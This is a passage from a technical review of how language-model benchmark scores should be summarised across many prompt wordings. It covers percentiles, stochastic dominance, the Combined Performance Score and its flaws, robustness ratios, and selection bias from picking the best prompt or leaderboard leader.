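| 60% | 0.527 | 0.680 | 0.643 |
| 80% | 0.550 | 0.690 | 0.693 |
| 100% (AvgP) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.724 |

C has the highest 40th percentile, but B has the highest average over the worst 40%, because C's score of 0.30 now counts.

*SHARP* (2026), a framework for measuring social harms, uses the average over the worst 5% of prompts as its main safety comparison, because this average reflects how severe the bad cases are. Its prompts are different questions rather than rewordings of one question, but the same calculation works for rewordings.

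The tail average is more sensitive than a percentile to a faulty paraphrase. Suppose the lowest ten of 100 templates all score 0.60. If one of them were garbled and scored zero instead, the 5th percentile would stay at 0.60, but the average of the worst 5% would fall to 0.48. An evaluator who reports the tail average should therefore read the lowest-scoring templates, which takes a few minutes when there are five.

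### Comparing two distributions without choosing a percentile

Any choice of percentile or tail share is somewhat arbitrary, but some comparisons don't require one. Model X has *first-order stochastic dominance* over model Y if X's score is at least as high as Y's at every percentile. Anyone who prefers higher scores would then choose X over Y for a random template. In the worked example, no model dominates another, because each has the highest score at some percentile.

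*Second-order* dominance is easier to achieve, because it only requires X's tail average to be at least as high for every share $\alpha$. In the table, B dominates A in this sense, even though A has the best single template. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) cites a result from the theory of financial risk that every risk-averse person prefers the dominant option. Risk-averse here means that an extra point is worth more to the person when the score is low than when it is high. Such a person would choose B over A if they had to take a random template. The result doesn't apply to a developer who can use A's 0.90 template for every query.

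Neither B nor C dominates the other, because C's tail average is higher at 80% and above. To measure how close a model comes to dominating, Nitsure and colleagues use a *violation ratio*. Let $G_X(p)$ be the area under model X's percentile curve up to $p$, which equals $p$ times the tail average. Then

$$\varepsilon(X,Y) = \frac{\int_0^1 \max\big(G_Y(p) - G_X(p),\, 0\big)^2\, dp}{\int_0^1 \big(G_Y(p) - G_X(p)\big)^2\, dp}$$

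The ratio is 0 if X dominates Y and 1 if Y dominates X. With B as X and C as Y, it is about 0.03, so B almost dominates C. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extends first-order dominance to several metrics at once.

A simpler approach is to report the mean and the standard deviation. *CreditAudit* (2026) does this across different system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's message) and adds a letter grade for stability. But unusually good results also raise the standard deviation, which then counts against the model. Suppose model Y scores 0.60 on all five templates, and model X scores 0.60 on four and 0.90 on the fifth. X is never worse than Y, yet its mean minus its standard deviation is 0.66 − 0.12 = 0.54, against 0.60 for Y. The letter grade also depends on how a model's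 standard deviation compares with those of the other models tested, so it can change when the evaluator adds models to the comparison.

### Ranges and pass thresholds

Two groups have reported more than one number. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025), an evaluation framework from the chipmaker NVIDIA, tested nine open models with ten prompts per benchmark, and also varied the order of the answer options and the random seed. It reports the mean, minimum and maximum accuracy, and a *consistency rate*. Ten prompts give 45 pairs of answers to each question, and the consistency rate is the share of pairs that agree, averaged over questions.

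On AGIEval, a set of questions from standardised exams, two models had almost the same maximum:

| Model | Mean | Minimum to maximum | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 70.2% | 68.8% to 72.4% | 82.3% |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 65.6% | 60.6% to 71.1% | 69.1% |

The full table shows that Yi is usually worse than a model twice its size and changes its answers more often. Someone who saw only the maximum scores might conclude that the two models perform equally well.

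The consistency rate detects changes in individual answers that cancel out in the template scores. In the earlier example of four prompts that each miss a different item, the spread is zero but only half of the pairs of answers agree. However, a model can be consistent without being accurate. When Nalbandyan and colleagues varied only the random seed, Qwen-2 7B had the highest consistency rate of any model on AGIEval, at 95.8%, but its accuracy was only 56.2%.

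The ranges depend heavily on whether one prompt is included. It told models to reply with only a single letter, which greatly lowered accuracy on both multiple-choice benchmarks, and Nalbandyan and colleagues left it out of the combined results to avoid exaggerating the ranges. Including it would lower Llama-3 70B's minimum on AGIEval from 68.8% to 61.0%. With only ten prompts, reporting the 5th percentile instead of the minimum wouldn't have solved this problem.

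Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, from the Wharton School, looked at the distribution over repeated attempts. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond 100 times per prompt, at temperature zero. They then counted a question as passed if the model was right in all 100 attempts, in at least 90, or in at least 51. The strictest threshold suits uses that tolerate no errors, and the 90% threshold suits those where a human level of error is acceptable. The 51% threshold is for someone who asks several times and takes the majority answer. With the standard prompt, the pass rates exceeded the 25% expected from guessing by the following amounts, in percentage points:

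| Right answers required | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| 90 of 100 | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| 51 of 100 | 21.7 | 14.1 |

At the strictest threshold, neither model was significantly above 25%, but that doesn't mean they were guessing. The 25% baseline only makes sense for a guesser who picks one option and sticks to it, because someone who guessed afresh on each attempt would almost never be right even 51 times out of 100.

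Whether the prompt seemed to matter also depended on the threshold. Removing the instruction on how to format the answer lowered GPT-4o's pass rate by 8.6 points at the strictest threshold, but by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points at the loosest. Starting the prompt with "Please" instead of "I order you to" raised or lowered GPT-4o's success rate by about 60 points on some individual questions, but made no significant difference to its overall pass rate at any threshold.

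### Leaderboards need one order

A leaderboard has to list models in some order, and different percentiles can give different orders. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) gives a reason to accept this. Different scores estimate different quantities, so an order by one shouldn't be read as an order by another. In *The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study with eight computer science researchers, participants wanted results broken down by subject instead of a single composite ranking. But they preferred leaderboards based on users' votes to those based on fixed benchmarks, so they didn't object to all rankings.

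Dominance can also produce a single order if one is necessary. Nitsure and colleagues average each model's violation ratios against all the others and rank the model with the lowest average first. In the worked example, this gives B, then C, then A. In their own experiments, Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard statistic, but close to last by dominance, because the win rate doesn't measure how badly a model fails. However, the dominance order favours risk-averse readers, so it is no more neutral than a ranking by AvgP.

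Publishing several statistics also lets each developer advertise the one that makes its model look best. Model A's developer would quote the 95th percentile, model B's the 5th, and model C's the median. A leaderboard can prevent this by choosing its headline statistic in advance and publishing the others beside it.

### The cost of a distribution

Running 100 templates on every item takes 100 times as much computation as an ordinary benchmark run. Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval to avoid most of this computation. It runs the language model on a small sample of cells in the score matrix, spread evenly over templates and items. It then fits a statistical model that predicts the chance of a right answer from the template and the item, uses it to estimate the missing cells, and calculates the percentiles from the completed matrix.

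This gave accurate estimates with the compute needed for two to four single-prompt runs. Estimating extreme percentiles generally took more data than estimating the median, which is a drawback when the 5th percentile is meant to serve as a warning.

Tironi and colleagues reduced the error further for very small budgets. They ignored which questions the model got right and fit a smooth curve to the templates' success rates. With 300 cells for each MMLU subject, or three questions per template, the average error of the estimated distribution was 3.68 points, compared with 8.53 for the version of PromptEval that uses the same information. With more data on MMLU, a version of PromptEval that also uses the text of the templates did better than their method. An error of 3.68 points is still large, since the gap between the best and worst templates within an MMLU subject is typically only about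 10 points.

Whether measuring the whole distribution is worth the money depends on the benchmark. Messing found that prompt variables explained only 2.7% of the variance in MMLU results. An evaluator can run a small pilot first and, if the prompt makes that little difference, spend the money on more items instead.

### Percentiles of which prompts?

A percentile depends on which prompts evaluators choose. If an evaluator adds five very bad templates to a set of 100, the 5th percentile drops from the fifth-lowest original score to the lowest original score, while the median barely moves. Polo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the set becomes "the key challenge" once evaluators use many prompts.

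Their own MMLU templates differ in formatting, such as whether they use dashes or colons, so the labels should be read with care. The 5th percentile on MMLU is the score with an unlucky format, and nobody has shown that beginners who type questions in their own words would score similarly. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compared machine-written prompts with ten human-written ones per task for the BGE models, and found similar score distributions in most cases. That is encouraging, but those prompts average about eight words, which leaves much less room for variation than a request to a chatbot.

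*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often a language model gives severely bad responses, and defines each probability relative to an explicit distribution of prompts. Evaluators who report percentiles can adopt the same good practice by publishing their templates and the weight given to each. If they also publish every template's score, readers can substitute their own weights. For example, model C's 5th percentile is 0.30 with equal weights, but a company that finds only 1% of its users write like the bad template can recalculate it as 0.80.

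## Blending peak and spread into one number

A company choosing one model for a product with forty features may prefer a single number per model to forty score distributions, but neither MaxP nor AvgP is enough on its own. Suppose developers have tuned the templates behind some of the features, and the product also has a chat box where users type whatever they like. MaxP predicts performance on the tuned features and AvgP predicts performance in the chat box, so the company needs a score that combines the two.

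Mizrahi and colleagues proposed a mixture for this kind of case. They start from *saturation*,

$$\mathrm{Sat} = 1 - (\mathrm{MaxP} - \mathrm{AvgP})$$

which is 1 when every template gives the same score and falls as the best template pulls away from the average. The *Combined Performance Score* (CPS) is

$$\mathrm{CPS} = \mathrm{Sat} \times \mathrm{MaxP}$$

They recommend it for choosing a model for a platform with many tasks, such as a chatbot with many functions, where the model should have a high peak and also cope with ordinary wordings. The worked example gives:

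| Model | MaxP | AvgP | Sat | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.648 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.710 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.724 | 0.874 | 0.743 |

Model A has the highest peak but comes last, because its average is 0.28 below its peak. Model C comes first, even though one of its templates scores only 0.30. That template affects CPS only by lowering the mean, since MinP isn't in the formula. A model with scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.80, 0.60 and 0 would have the same MaxP and AvgP as model A, and therefore the same CPS, although one of its templates never works.

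### How much weight the peak gets

Mizrahi and colleagues don't work out how CPS relates to the mean and the maximum, but it only takes a line of algebra. Multiplying out the formula gives

$$\mathrm{CPS} = \mathrm{MaxP} \times \mathrm{AvgP} + (1 - \mathrm{MaxP}) \times \mathrm{MaxP}$$

This is a weighted average of AvgP and MaxP, in which the weight on AvgP is MaxP itself. Subtracting AvgP from both sides gives

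$$\mathrm{CPS} - \mathrm{AvgP} = (1 - \mathrm{MaxP})(\mathrm{MaxP} - \mathrm{AvgP})$$

Neither factor can be negative, so CPS always lies between the mean and the maximum. As MaxP approaches 1, CPS approaches the mean.

The weights are hard to justify for a real platform. Suppose a share $q$ of requests goes through tuned templates and the rest arrive in randomly chosen wordings. The platform's expected accuracy is then

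$$q \times \mathrm{MaxP} + (1 - q) \times \mathrm{AvgP}$$

CPS equals this only if $q = 1 - \mathrm{MaxP}$, which is 10% for model A, 26% for B and 15% for C. But $q$ depends on how the company built its product and doesn't change when the company switches models.

The weights also make a weak model's CPS depend mostly on its best template. On the rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B had a MaxP of 0.74 and an AvgP of 0.17, so its CPS is 0.32. A model that scored 0.30 with every template would have a CPS of 0.30 and rank lower. But the platform would do better with that model unless more than about 23% of requests used Falcon's best template.

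### When a better model gets a lower score

CPS can fall when a model improves. Suppose a model has an average of 0.50 over ten prompts and scores 0.80 with the best one. Its developer then raises the score on that prompt to 0.90 and changes nothing else:

| | AvgP | MaxP | Sat | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.560 |
| After | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.549 |

The new model scores at least as high as the old one with every prompt, so it first-order stochastically dominates the old model. Nobody who prefers higher scores would choose the old model, but a leaderboard that uses CPS would rank it higher.

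This happens because a higher MaxP also lowers saturation. With many prompts, improving one of them barely changes the mean, so CPS starts to fall once MaxP passes the midpoint between AvgP and 1. For a model with an average of 0.50, that midpoint is 0.75.

Mizrahi and colleagues compare CPS to the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of all actual positives that it finds). The harmonic mean of two numbers is twice their product divided by their sum. Unlike CPS, F1 never falls when one of its two inputs rises and the other stays the same. The harmonic mean of MaxP and AvgP would rise from 0.615 to 0.651 in the example. It would also rank A above B in the worked example, with 0.734 against 0.719, so the choice of formula matters even when blending the same two numbers.

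On a leaderboard, a lower CPS doesn't show that a model is worse on average or at its best. Developers who choose their own prompts can sometimes raise their CPS by leaving out an unusually good one. Fixing the prompts for everyone prevents this, but the ranking can still be misleading.

CPS is also slightly more sensitive to faulty paraphrases than AvgP and MaxP, the two scores it combines. When Mizrahi and colleagues removed the faulty paraphrases, Kendall's tau between the old and new CPS rankings was 0.95 on one benchmark and 0.97 on the other. For both AvgP and MaxP, it was between 0.96 and 0.99. All of these values are high, so this is a minor drawback.

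### An Italian leaderboard that uses CPS

In *Evalita-LLM*, Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues (2025) adopted CPS for a benchmark of ten tasks in Italian, from sentiment analysis to summarising news. They wanted several prompts per task because a single prompt may unfairly favour one model over another. They also noted that researchers have no agreed way to write benchmark prompts and often copy them from other datasets, and that a model may have seen a well-known prompt in training.

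Each multiple-choice task has six templates. All of them contain a question or an unfinished statement, and some add a description of the task or a list of the possible answers. Tasks that require the model to write text have two each, because they take more computation. Magnini, Madeddu and colleagues started with about 20 candidate prompts per task and discarded those on which models generally did poorly (*A Leaderboard for Benchmarking LLMs on Italian*, 2025). This screening reduces the computation needed to run the benchmark, but it probably raises the average and the saturation above what users would get with unscreened prompts.

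The team tried out the tasks on six anonymous models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one task, models had to find the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Two of the models show how CPS can favour the less stable one (scores in percent):

| Model | Template 1 | Template 2 | AvgP | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-4 | 39.49 | 40.07 | 39.78 | 39.95 |
| LLM-6 | 48.31 | 28.20 | 38.26 | 43.45 |

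LLM-4 has the higher average, and its two scores differ by less than a point. LLM-6's scores differ by 20 points, but it leads by CPS because the formula gives its best score more than half of the weight. On a task this hard, a large gap between templates lowers a model's CPS only slightly. Which prompt did best also depended partly on formatting, since the models had to write each name and its type with a dollar sign between them. In the later leaderboard tests, adding five solved examples to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's CPS on this task from 7.93 to 40.3. Magnini and colleagues attribute such gains mainly to better formatting.

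The opposite problem occurs on an easier task, in which models match a user's question to one of four answers from a public body's list of frequently asked questions. The public leaderboard run by EVALITA gives these scores:

| Model | Solved examples in prompt | AvgP | MaxP | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-SuperNova-Lite | 5 | 51.00 | 91.52 | 54.43 |
| calme-3.2-instruct-78b | 5 | 53.49 | 99.75 | 53.60 |
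| Mistral-Small-24B | 0 | 53.45 | 97.51 | 54.55 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5 | 53.45 | 99.25 | 53.79 |

The calme model has a higher average and maximum than SuperNova-Lite, but a lower CPS. Mistral-Small has the same average with and without examples, but with examples its best score is higher and its CPS is lower.

The gap between average and maximum on this task, and therefore the low saturation, has little to do with how models cope with ordinary rewording. Two of the six templates list the four answers with letters and ask the model to pick one. The other four don't list the answers, and the evaluation software instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each answer. In the development tests, one model scored 98% with a template that lists the answers and about 28% with each of the four that don't. Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule, which penalises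 long answers. When Magnini and colleagues adjusted for length, that model's score on the plain question rose from 28.9% to 39.9%.

However, the effect on the top of the overall ranking is small. The leaderboard averages CPS over the ten tasks, and for the top seven entries that average is only 0.4 to 1.1 points above the average of AvgP, the mean across prompts. Ranking by AvgP would leave the first three (Mistral-Large, Tulu 3 70B and Llama 3.3 70B) in the same order. Qwen2.5-72B would move from sixth to fourth, but by a margin of only about 0.1 points.

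Other researchers have used CPS for things besides prompts. *Reason-Plan-ReAct* (2025), which proposes a way of building AI agents for business tasks, takes the maximum and average over six language models instead of over templates. A high CPS then means that an agent design works well with its best model and not much worse with the others. The formula is the same, so improving a design's results with its best model could lower its CPS.

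### Subtracting the spread from the mean

Another common blend is the mean minus some multiple $k$ of the standard deviation across prompts. In the worked example, the standard deviation is 0.16 for model A, 0.03 for B and 0.21 for C:

| $k$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (AvgP) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.724 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.697 | 0.703 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

C leads if $k$ is below about 0.13, and B leads if it is higher. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of $k$, which has no obvious right value. C's bad template lowers its score more here than under CPS, because it raises the standard deviation as well as lowering the mean. As with CPS, one unusually good template can lower a model's score.

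Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, used a similar formula for a different purpose, which was to choose a prompt for one model. They tested 20 prompts on random samples of 50, 100 or 200 questions and gave each prompt the score

$$\bar{s} - z\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the prompt's mean accuracy over $K$ samples, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its accuracy between samples, and $z$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty shrinks as $K$ grows, because it represents uncertainty about the prompt's true accuracy, which more testing reduces. A penalty for sensitivity to wording shouldn't shrink in this way, since a model that handles some wordings badly will still do so however often evaluators test it. Anyone who borrows the formula to rank models should therefore leave out the $\sqrt{K}$.

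Du and colleagues tested the penalty by choosing a prompt on four samples, measuring its accuracy on a fifth, and repeating this until each of the five samples had served as the test. They used three small open models, two benchmarks and three sample sizes, with $z = 1$. Prompts chosen with the penalty had higher average accuracy than those chosen by the plain mean in 6 of the 18 cases, the same in 8 and lower in 4. The largest gain was from 22.8% to 31.2%, for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with samples of 50, but both figures had standard deviations of around 13 points across the five tests. Du and colleagues describe the method as consistently matching or beating the mean on GSM8K, although it did worse in two of the nine cases there. The penalty seems harmless, but these results are weak evidence that it helps.

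### Dividing by a baseline

Saturation subtracts the average from the maximum, so it treats a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 the same as a fall from 0.12 to 0.02. The first model has lost a ninth of its correct answers and the second has lost most of them. Dividing avoids this. *Modeling Variants of Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2025), which covers models that handle both images and text, introduces a Prompt Robustness Score of

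$$\frac{\text{best score} - \text{mean of the other scores}}{\text{best score}}$$

This ratio compares related kinds of template, such as those with positive and negative sentiment. For the five templates in the worked example, it is 39% for model A, 7% for B and 19% for C, where lower is better. Like the spread, the ratio does not measure accuracy, so an evaluator has to report accuracy beside it.

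Rabanser and colleagues use a ratio in their study of how reliable AI agents are. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. One was a verified set of 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*, and the other was GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, lower-case text and small typos. Their measure of prompt robustness is

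$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on the rewritten prompts}}{\text{accuracy on the original prompts}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent whose accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.60 scores 0.75. Because the formula compares two averages, changes on individual tasks can cancel out, as they can in AvgP.

The cap at 1 also biases the score downward. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on each of 26 tasks, however the prompt is worded. The evaluators run each task's original prompt five times and each of its five rewrites once. About half the time, the agent will by chance do slightly worse on the rewrites and score below 1. When it does slightly better, the cap keeps its score at 1. Its expected score is therefore about 0.96, so a small shortfall on the airline tasks is no evidence of a problem.

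Rabanser and colleagues found that most leading models lost very little accuracy on those tasks when the wording changed, but several models lost a lot on GAIA. They suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas an agent doing open-ended research may search for the wrong thing and build on the mistake. The newest models were generally a little more robust than older ones. Since the rewritten prompts contained typos as well as new wordings, the ratio doesn't show which caused the losses. The typos may have caused more of them, because small word-level errors in *Brittlebench* reduced Claude Opus 4.5's performance far more than paraphrases did.

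The study also measured how well agents cope with failing tools and with changes in data formats, and most models scored close to 1 on both. Robustness is the average of these two measures and prompt robustness. Overall reliability is the average of robustness, consistency between runs, and predictability, which measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Prompt robustness counts for one ninth of the overall score, so an agent that lost 30% of its accuracy when users reworded their requests would lose only 0.033 overall.

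Such dilution is the reason Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score. They calculate a separate safety score as

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}$$

where severity runs up to 1 for the most serious kind. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity on 1% of tasks scores 0.99. If safety were a fourth equal part of the overall score, those violations would lower the total by 0.0025, which could easily be less than the gain from slightly steadier running costs. They therefore treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

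### Whose weights?

Mizrahi and colleagues warn against "a coarse catch-all metric", but CPS can be used as one. They intended it for one kind of user, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by CPS applies it to everyone.

Companies with the same kind of product can need different weights. In the worked example, the expected-accuracy formula ranks model C first if $q$, the share of requests that go through tuned templates, is below about 68%, and model A first if $q$ is higher. The formula never ranks B first, but B does come first if the company instead scores each model by its mean minus as little as a fifth of the standard deviation.

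*Beyond Fluency* (2026) describes a similar choice between current models on a test of Saudi dialect and culture, where answers can lose points as well as gain them. The test's prompts are different tasks, not rewordings of one. GPT-5.6 had the highest median, at 61.5%, but its scores also varied the most, and its worst was −44.8%. Gemini 3.7's best score was lower than GPT-5.6's, but it had about half the standard deviation and only one negative score. A company that can't tolerate an occasional severe failure may prefer Gemini, while one whose staff check every answer may prefer GPT-5.6.

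A fixed formula can be defended as a starting point. Rabanser and colleagues weight their three components equally by default, but they advise users to look at the separate measures and to reweight or drop components to suit their purpose. Someone who wants an agent for brainstorming, for instance, may not want it to give the same ideas every time. Equal weights are easy to understand and harder to manipulate than weights chosen after seeing the results. They are still a choice, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of measures is subjective.

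*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports average performance and robustness separately instead of combining them. It also distinguishes the gap between a model's best and worst templates from the variation on individual items. This is more informative than a blend, but a reader who has to pick one model must still decide how much average performance to give up for robustness.

A leaderboard can make that decision easier by publishing separate statistics alongside the combined score. EVALITA lists each model's average, standard deviation and best score for every task beside its CPS, so a company that knows its own $q$ can calculate the expected accuracy. On the frequently-asked-questions task, calme-3.2-instruct-78b has a higher expected accuracy than SuperNova-Lite for every possible value of $q$, despite its lower CPS.

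## Why the best and worst scores depend on how many prompts were tried

As an evaluator draws more prompts from a pool, the best score (MaxP) tends to rise and the worst (MinP) tends to fall, while the expected average stays the same. MaxP and MinP therefore depend on how many prompts were tried as well as on the model.

Cao and colleagues measured how much the number of prompts matters for Llama-2-70B-chat, using their eleven wordings of each request. For each number of wordings from 1 to 11, they took every possible set of that size, found the worst and best score in each set, and averaged the results:

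| Wordings | Worst | Best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18 | 29.18 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 21.01 | 37.34 | 16.33 |
| 3 | 17.48 | 41.97 | 24.49 |
| 5 | 13.95 | 47.55 | 33.60 |
| 8 | 11.19 | 52.18 | 40.99 |
| 11 | 9.38 | 54.86 | 45.48 |

The model and the requests are the same in every row, and the average score is always 29.18. Cao and colleagues settled on ten paraphrases because the best and worst scores were levelling off. The changes do get smaller, but the eleventh wording still raised the best score by 0.75 points and lowered the worst by 0.55. A benchmark with five wordings would give this model a worst score 4.6 points higher than a benchmark with eleven would.

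As more prompts are tried, the best score tends to rise and the worst tends to fall, for two reasons. Some wordings suit the model better than others, and a larger set of prompts is more likely to include very good and very bad ones. Each score also depends partly on luck, so a larger set is more likely to produce an unusually high or low score by chance.

### What luck does on its own

Take again a model that is indifferent to wording and has a 0.70 chance of answering any item correctly, so that each prompt's score on 100 items has a standard error of 0.046. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the expected best score over $n$ prompts is

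$$0.70 + \kappa_n \times 0.046$$

where $\kappa_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected worst score is the same distance below 0.70. For 20 prompts $\kappa_n$ is about 1.87, so the evaluator can expect a best score of about 0.79 and a worst of about 0.61, even though the prompts are equally good.

| Prompts | $\kappa_n$ | Worst and best, 100 items | Worst and best, 1,000 items |
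|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.647 to 0.753 | 0.683 to 0.717 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.614 to 0.786 | 0.673 to 0.727 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.585 to 0.815 | 0.664 to 0.736 |

Adding prompts slowly widens the range between the best and worst scores, while adding test items narrows it much faster. With 20 prompts, using ten times as many items reduces the shift from 0.086 to 0.027.

This calculation treats all items as equally hard, which overstates the effect of luck. Real items differ in difficulty, and evaluators run every prompt on the same ones. A very hard item lowers every prompt's score, so it doesn't help one prompt beat another. Suppose that the model always gets 60 of the 100 items right, always gets 20 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 20. Its expected score is still 0.70, but only those 20 items can separate the prompts. The standard deviation between prompts falls to

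$$\frac{\sqrt{20 \times 0.25}}{100} \approx 0.022$$

and the expected best of 20 prompts falls from 0.786 to 0.742.

Testing more items doesn't remove the effect of chance on item-level best and worst scores, because the evaluator takes the best or worst result for each item before averaging. If the model has a 0.70 chance of answering each item correctly, whichever wording is used, and the evaluator runs each of $k$ wordings once, the expected worst case is $0.7^k$ and the expected best case is $1 - 0.3^k$. With five wordings these are 0.17 and 0.998, however many items there are. Repeated runs reduce the effect only slowly. If the evaluator runs each of the five wordings ten times on every item and averages those ten results before taking the worst, the expected worst case is still only 0.53, although no wording is worse than any other.

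The best and worst scores in the Llama table are taken separately for each item, so chance in the model's answers or in the judging may explain part of the fall from 29.18 to 9.38. For creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance in outputs to repeated sampling from the same model.

### Choosing and scoring on the same items

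Luck becomes selection bias when an evaluator picks the prompt with the highest score and then reports that same score. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the best-measured of $K$ candidates. When the evaluator starts from a fresh set of items, the expected overstatement is

$$\mathrm{E}[\text{measured} - \text{true}] = (1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

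where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores and $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates. If every difference is real, $h^2$ is 1 and the winner's score is unbiased. If every difference is luck, $h^2$ is 0 and so is the winner's real advantage.

Most searches are somewhere in between. Suppose the true scores of 20 prompts have a standard deviation of 0.04, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.046. Then $\sigma$ is about 0.061 and $h^2$ about 0.43. On average, the top-scoring prompt will score 0.11 above the mean, of which about 0.05 comes from the prompt being better and 0.06 from luck.

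An optimiser that accepts a revised prompt only if it scores higher than the current one can make the bias worse. Suppose a revision actually lowers accuracy by 2 points, and the standard error of the comparison is also 2 points. The optimiser will still accept the revision by luck about 16% of the time. When it does, the revision will appear to have raised accuracy by about 1 point on average, according to the same paper's calculation.

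Choosing the prompt with the best score inflates that score even though the language model learns nothing from the items. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that researchers who use a model to label texts need separate evaluation data because they chose the prompt by its score, not because the model might have memorised the answers. The risk is greatest with few items. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) acknowledges that its winning score is inflated because the optimiser picked the winner on 24 validation tasks, using a judge whose scores vary from run to run.

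Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated a contest between two systems with exactly the same ability. System B tried 3 prompts or other configurations on 500 items and reported the best score. System A did the same with between 3 and 50:

| A's tries | Overstatement of A's score (points) | How often A beat B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 48.3% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 62.1% |
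| 10 | 3.1 | 76.4% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 86.3% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 94.0% |

With 50 tries, A won 94% of the time only because it had tried more prompts. When each system was tested on its own items, the one with more tries won 71% to 88% of the time, depending on how many tries each had.

The bias was smaller when Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. The winning prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method. But these figures overstate selection bias. Part of the gap is the best prompt's real advantage, because the reference value weights all shortlisted prompts nearly equally. For example, two prompts that score 0.40 and 0.30 get weights of about 52% and 48%.

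Another comparison in the same data avoids most of this problem. Zhang and colleagues also picked the highest-scoring prompt on half of the items, scored it on the other half, and averaged the scores over ten random splits. These averages were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the scores from picking and scoring on all the items. Even this gap isn't entirely bias, because picking the best prompt is slightly less reliable with half the items.

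### Prompt hacking

Developers can benefit from selection bias without meaning to. In Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's study of six embedding models, most models' official scores tended to be above the model's median across prompts. The benchmark software behind those scores runs each model with one prompt per task and lets developers supply their own. A developer may have reported the prompt that worked best during development. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call it *prompt hacking* to report only a favourable prompt while following the benchmark's rules. They compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and publish one that gives a significant result.

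In a test of how far prompt choice could change a ranking, each of the six models could reach first place if it got its best prompt on every task and the other five got their worst. This included bge-small, which started last. But one party would have to choose every model's prompt, as researchers might when they compare their own model with its rivals in a paper.

On a public leaderboard, developers control only their own prompts. When Kostiuk and Enevoldsen gave bge-large its best prompts and left the other models on their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. That rise is uncertain, because across random resamples of the datasets and prompts, bge-large's average rank was 3.9 with its best prompts and 4.1 with its defaults. The two leading models kept the top two average ranks whichever model got its best prompts. In this study, giving rivals bad prompts changed the ranking far more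 than finding good prompts for one's own model, so readers of a comparison should check who chose the rivals' prompts.

### The winner's curse on leaderboards

Picking the top model from a leaderboard produces the same bias as picking the top prompt from a list. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on 14 benchmarks. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of tasks with replacement, smaller than the full benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, the sample has 268.
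2. Rank the models on the sample, and record how far the winner's score there exceeds its score on the full benchmark.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excess.
4. Multiply the average by $\sqrt{m/N}$, where $m$ is the size of the sample and $N$ the size of the benchmark, because a larger set of tasks contains less noise. Subtract the result from the leader's score.

The estimated overstatement ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven of the benchmarks. It was largest on a test of instruction following with 50 tasks and 81 models, and smallest on a benchmark with 988 tasks and 63 models. On SWE-bench Verified, the two models tied for first scored 79.2%, or 78.3% after correction. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score during 2025 were smaller than the estimated overstatement of 0.9 points.

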